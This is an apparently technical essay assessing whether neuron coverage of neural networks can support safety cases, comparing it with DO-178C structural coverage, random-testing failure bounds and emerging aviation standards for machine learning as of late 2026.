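Zhou and colleagues found that activation coverage differs between ordinary queries and jailbreak queries, which try to make a model produce harmful output. They used this difference to classify queries with an average accuracy of 93.61%. Coverage is therefore useful for detection, which requires judging only one query at a time. The adequacy of a test suite, however, depends on which kinds of input are missing from it. For example, a thousand rewordings of one jailbreak query could all trigger the detector while leaving every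 other kind of failure untested.

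## What coverage can support in a safety argument

In their concolic testing paper, Sun and colleagues use coverage as a proxy for confidence in a network's safety. Huang and colleagues justify this in their survey by arguing that high coverage suggests tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, which lowers the chance of undetected bugs. They want such tests to support an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

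Written out in full, the argument from coverage to safety has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Neurons, or pairs or sets of them, are meaningful units of the network's behaviour.
2. Faults show when tests exercise those units.
3. The oracle recognises the resulting failures.
4. The tests resemble the inputs that the system will meet in use.
5. Therefore, a suite with high coverage and few failures shows that the risk is low.

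### Neurons as units of behaviour

Harel-Canada and colleagues objected to the first premise because single neurons often respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Another objection, a mathematical one, is that two networks can compute the same function and have different coverage.

In the running example, multiplying all the weights into $n_{2,1}$ and $n_{2,3}$ by ten and dividing the weights out of them by ten doesn't change the values layer 3 receives for any input. But at a threshold of 1, it raises the coverage of the tests (0, 1) and (0, −1) from 67% of the neurons to 100%. A threshold of zero avoids this problem, but adding six neurons that never turn on would still halve the coverage rate without changing the network's outputs.

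Code coverage also depends on how a program is written. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to monitor a stop light. One programmer might set `Red_On` to `Red_Light`, and another to `not Green_Light and not Yellow_Light`. MC/DC requires two tests for the first version and three for the second. A reviewer can still question the programmer's reason for choosing either version, but cannot do the same for the weights of $n_{2,1}$ because nobody chose them.

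Larger units might fit the network's behaviour better, but in Berthier and colleagues' example, the features that DeepConcolic extracts from whole layers captured only part of that behaviour.

### Exercising a unit and exposing its faults

A test of a program can leave whole blocks of code unexecuted. Usman and colleagues point out that almost every test of a neural network exercises almost every neuron, and that behaviour changes because the neurons' values change. They conclude that activating a neuron once, or a few times, may not be enough to expose a weakness. The experiments on image classifiers support this, since neuron coverage rarely correlated with failures among suites of equal size.

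The second premise is more convincing in reverse. A test cannot reveal a faulty weight on a connection from a neuron it does not activate, so low coverage can be a reason to doubt a test suite, even though high coverage is not a reason to trust one.

### Recognising failures on realistic inputs

With DeepConcolic's distance-based oracle, "few failures" means only that the network is stable around the labelled images, not that its answers are right elsewhere.

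A simulator, like the one that generated TinyTaxiNet's runway images, can provide a better oracle. It records where it has placed the aircraft, so testers can check the network's output on any image it renders, however unusual. But relying on a simulator makes the argument depend more heavily on the fourth premise, because simulated runways may differ from real ones.

Tests generated for coverage, such as DeepXplore's white road scenes, often don't resemble real inputs. Huang and colleagues reply that tests should be both natural and diverse. That is a good reason to search widely for faults, but it doesn't show how often those faults would occur in use.

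### From few failures to low risk

Even if all four premises held, the conclusion would not follow without some measure of the remaining risk. "Few failures" could mean that the network is robust or that the search was weak. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with SS coverage on handwritten digits, the share of adversarial tests ranged from 0.02% to 18.9%, depending on the networks and the set-up. A safety case that cited the 0.02% would have to show that the low figure was due to the network and not the set-up.

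Researchers who develop testing tools treat finding many adversarial examples as a sign that a tool is effective, but the same result suggests that the network is unsafe.

Random testing gives a clearer result. If a network fails on a share p of the inputs in use, its chance of passing n independent tests drawn from the operational profile is $(1-p)^n$. For 3,000 tests, this chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

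If the network passes all 3,000 tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. With one failure, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the oracle recognises every failure. But 3,000 video frames might come from only 30 drives. If all the frames from a drive tend to pass or fail together, the 3,000 frames provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which support a bound of only about 10%. If the oracle misses half of the failures at random, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The method is also impractical for very low failure rates, because showing that a network fails on fewer than one input in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

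Complete neuron coverage supports no such bound. In the running example, keep the output layer from the earlier section, in which the first output is twice that of $n_{3,1}$ and the second equals that of $n_{3,3}$. The tests (0, 1) and (0, −1) cover every neuron at a threshold of zero, and both receive the second label. Suppose this label is correct for every input. The suite then has 100% coverage and no failures. Now suppose that in use $x_2$ is always 1 and $x_1$ is spread evenly over one of these ranges:

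| Range of $x_1$ in use | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0 | 0% |
| 0 to 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 100% |

The network switches to the wrong label when $x_1$ passes 2/27, or about 0.074. The test results are the same in all three cases, so a tester cannot use them to predict the failure rate. Ten random tests from the second range would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure.

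### What structural coverage does in DO-178C

If coverage supports no failure rate, it may seem odd that aviation relies on it. But structural coverage has a different role in DO-178C, where the process works as follows:

1. Engineers write requirements for the software, including all those that a separate safety assessment has identified.
2. They write tests from the requirements, which also determine the expected results.
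3. They check that every requirement has adequate tests.
4. They run the tests and record which parts of the code the tests did not exercise.
5. They find out why and resolve each gap.

In the earlier program `check`, tests written from the requirements might never reach `fail()`. The engineers may have forgotten a test, or they may have made a design decision in the code without recording it as a requirement. It is also possible that no requirement calls for this branch, which would make it an unintended function that could affect safety. Measuring coverage reveals the untested branch, and the engineers can use the requirements to help decide which explanation is right.

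According to Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, the guidance claims that structural coverage analysis confirms whether the requirements-based tests covered the code to the required extent, and that it identifies unintended functions. Neither claim is an estimate of how many faults the tests would find. Holloway finds it intuitive that executing more code should increase confidence, but the official rationale adds little to this intuition for the lower software levels. For level C, the committee "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory.

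The committee adopted MC/DC as a compromise. It wanted tests to fully explore every logical expression in level A software, but recognised that trying all combinations was impractical. The method was derived from hardware logic testing, and three aircraft programmes had already applied it to software.

Coverage is also only one part of the reasoning. Holloway explains that under DO-178C, correct software counts as safe only on the assumption that the requirements already include everything needed for safety. When the guidance was new, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. That record is evidence for the whole process, not for coverage alone.

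Even in this role, coverage can miss an unintended function. Suppose engineers test the second version of the stop-light code with the red, green and yellow lights on in turn. These three tests achieve full MC/DC, and the code passes them all. But if a power cut turns off every light, the code still reports red, because neither green nor yellow is on. Engineers would test for this only if a requirement covered power cuts.

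### Why neuron coverage cannot take over this role

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to US regulators by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the main obstacle. Engineers can trace conventional source code to functional requirements, but in machine learning the training process produces the low-level design, which nobody can trace directly to functional needs.

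Engineers therefore cannot carry out the fifth step of the process for a neuron. Suppose a test suite never activates $n_{2,2}$. No requirement refers to that neuron, so engineers cannot use the requirements to decide whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the neuron is unnecessary. Adding a test that activates the neuron doesn't help either, because nobody has specified what it should do. The concept of an unintended function is also meaningless here, since nobody intended a function for any particular neuron.

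Hayhurst and colleagues quote RTCA, which published DO-178B, as saying that a test exercises code only if someone also compares the code's behaviour with the requirement it traces to. A test can count towards neuron coverage, however, even if nobody knows the correct output.

RTCA also distinguishes structural coverage analysis from structural testing, in which engineers write tests from the code. Structural testing does not satisfy DO-178B's coverage objective, because tests written from the code cannot reveal that the programmer forgot a requirement. If the analysis finds untested code, any additional tests must still come from requirements. DeepConcolic generates tests from the network's structure, so it is closer to structural testing. However, it takes the expected label from the labelled data, which avoids the temptation in structural testing to treat the program's own output as the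 expected result.

### Coverage of operating conditions and data

Engineers can still trace tests of a learned component to requirements if the test conditions describe the world outside the network. For a network that guides an aircraft along a runway, these conditions might include the time of day, the weather, the state of the markings and the distance from the centre line. If the system must work at dusk in rain and the test suite has no images of those conditions, engineers must either add tests or exclude those conditions from the system's permitted use. They can check the training data for the same gaps.

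The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations. Quantitative projection coverage, a criterion included in the survey by Huang and colleagues, addresses this problem by considering only a few conditions at a time. It requires a minimum number of examples for each combination of their values, with higher minimums for more important combinations. With ten conditions taken two at a time, there are 405 pairs of values, and a single test covers 45 of them.

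In the running example, suppose the network must give the second label whenever $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ is between −0.1 and 0.1. The two tests with 100% neuron coverage reveal no failures, but dividing the range of $x_1$ into 20 equal intervals and testing one input in each would reveal at least two, in the intervals above 0.08.

This approach depends on engineers thinking of the right conditions. If nobody lists snow, coverage can reach 100% without a single snowy image. The network may also fail on some images within a covered combination, so this kind of coverage does not give a failure rate either. Its advantage is that people can understand a gap and decide what to do about it.

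### Guidance for learned components in late 2026

Aviation's main standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE, is still a draft. In August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

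According to the 2025 presentation, the first edition covers only supervised learning in which the model does not change after deployment. It also excludes software above level C, or the equivalent in air traffic management. At level C, DO-178C requires statement coverage but not MC/DC, so the objectives for conventional software at this level include no direct counterpart to a version of MC/DC for neurons.

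The presentation describes system-level requirements that guide performance, data quality and the development process. It equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. Such evidence is closer to the 3,000 random tests than to a neuron coverage rate, but the presentation is too short to establish which measures the full standard will accept.

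The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules as well as guidance. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the specifications as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

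EASA's technical guidance is in its concept paper on AI. The second issue covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, and opened it to comments for ten weeks. The new rules and the third issue are still proposals, so developers cannot yet rely on either as a settled basis for approval.

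Outside aviation, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), on testing AI-based systems, describes neuron coverage and some related criteria, including sign-sign coverage. Technical reports are informative, so this one does not require any particular coverage rate. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) calls for an assurance argument for AI systems. A manufacturer that used neuron coverage in such an argument would still have to defend the premises above.

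### Defensible uses of coverage

Coverage can support more modest claims, such as that a team looked for untested behaviour and investigated what it found.

**Finding dead neurons and untested regions.** Usman and colleagues added a display to DNNCov that colours each neuron by how many tests activate it, so neurons that never activate are easy to spot. Knowing the permitted inputs can sometimes show whether such a neuron is unnecessary or the tests are inadequate. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, the network from the running example accepts only inputs between 0 and 1. The neuron $n_{2,2}$ has the value $-2x_2$, which is never positive in this range, so engineers could remove it without changing any answer.

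In larger networks, engineers can rarely prove that a neuron never turns on, but they can estimate how often it does. If a chosen neuron stays off for 3,000 independent inputs from the operational profile, they can be 95% confident that it turns on for fewer than about 0.1% of inputs in use. If 100 neurons stay off, the bound on each neuron that holds for all 100 at once is about 0.25%. A rarely active neuron may still matter in an emergency, so rarity alone does not justify removing it. DeepConcolic can search for an input that turns the neuron on, and a person can then judge whether the system could ever meet such an input.

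A team can calculate coverage without labels, so it can use coverage to diversify its tests when it has 100,000 unlabelled images but can label only 1,000. Choosing images that reach new ranges of neuron values is one way to avoid labelling near-duplicates. The evidence that this finds more natural failures than random choice is weak, so the team should compare the two methods on its own data. It also needs a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

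A comparison of test suites is fair only if the network, the thresholds and the number of tests are the same. Counting the tests that meet each condition can also show differences that don't appear in the coverage rate. When Usman and colleagues replaced 10% of a suite with adversarial images, VV coverage did not change, but the average number of test pairs covering each neuron pair rose from about 35,000 to 44,000.

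Usman and colleagues also suggest two riskier uses. The first is to shrink a test set if a smaller one achieves the same coverage. On their LeNet-5 network, a tenth of the 10,000 test images reached the maximum neuron coverage. The network was 92.8% accurate, so it misclassified about 720 of the 10,000 images. If these failures were spread evenly, discarding the other 9,000 images would remove about 650 of the failures. The second use is to choose between two models by preferring the one with higher coverage. But rescaling a network's weights can change its coverage without changing its behaviour, so higher coverage does not make a network the better choice.

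When a network fails, engineers can debug it by comparing its neuron values on the failed input with those on similar inputs that it labels correctly. The differences may suggest where to look, but they do not prove the cause. A sudden rise in boundary coverage can also be a sign of a problem in new data, as it was for the images with a hidden trigger. Engineers could then inspect the images responsible before using them for training. If they retrain the network, they need to run a new series of random tests, because a failure rate measured on the old network does not apply to the new one.
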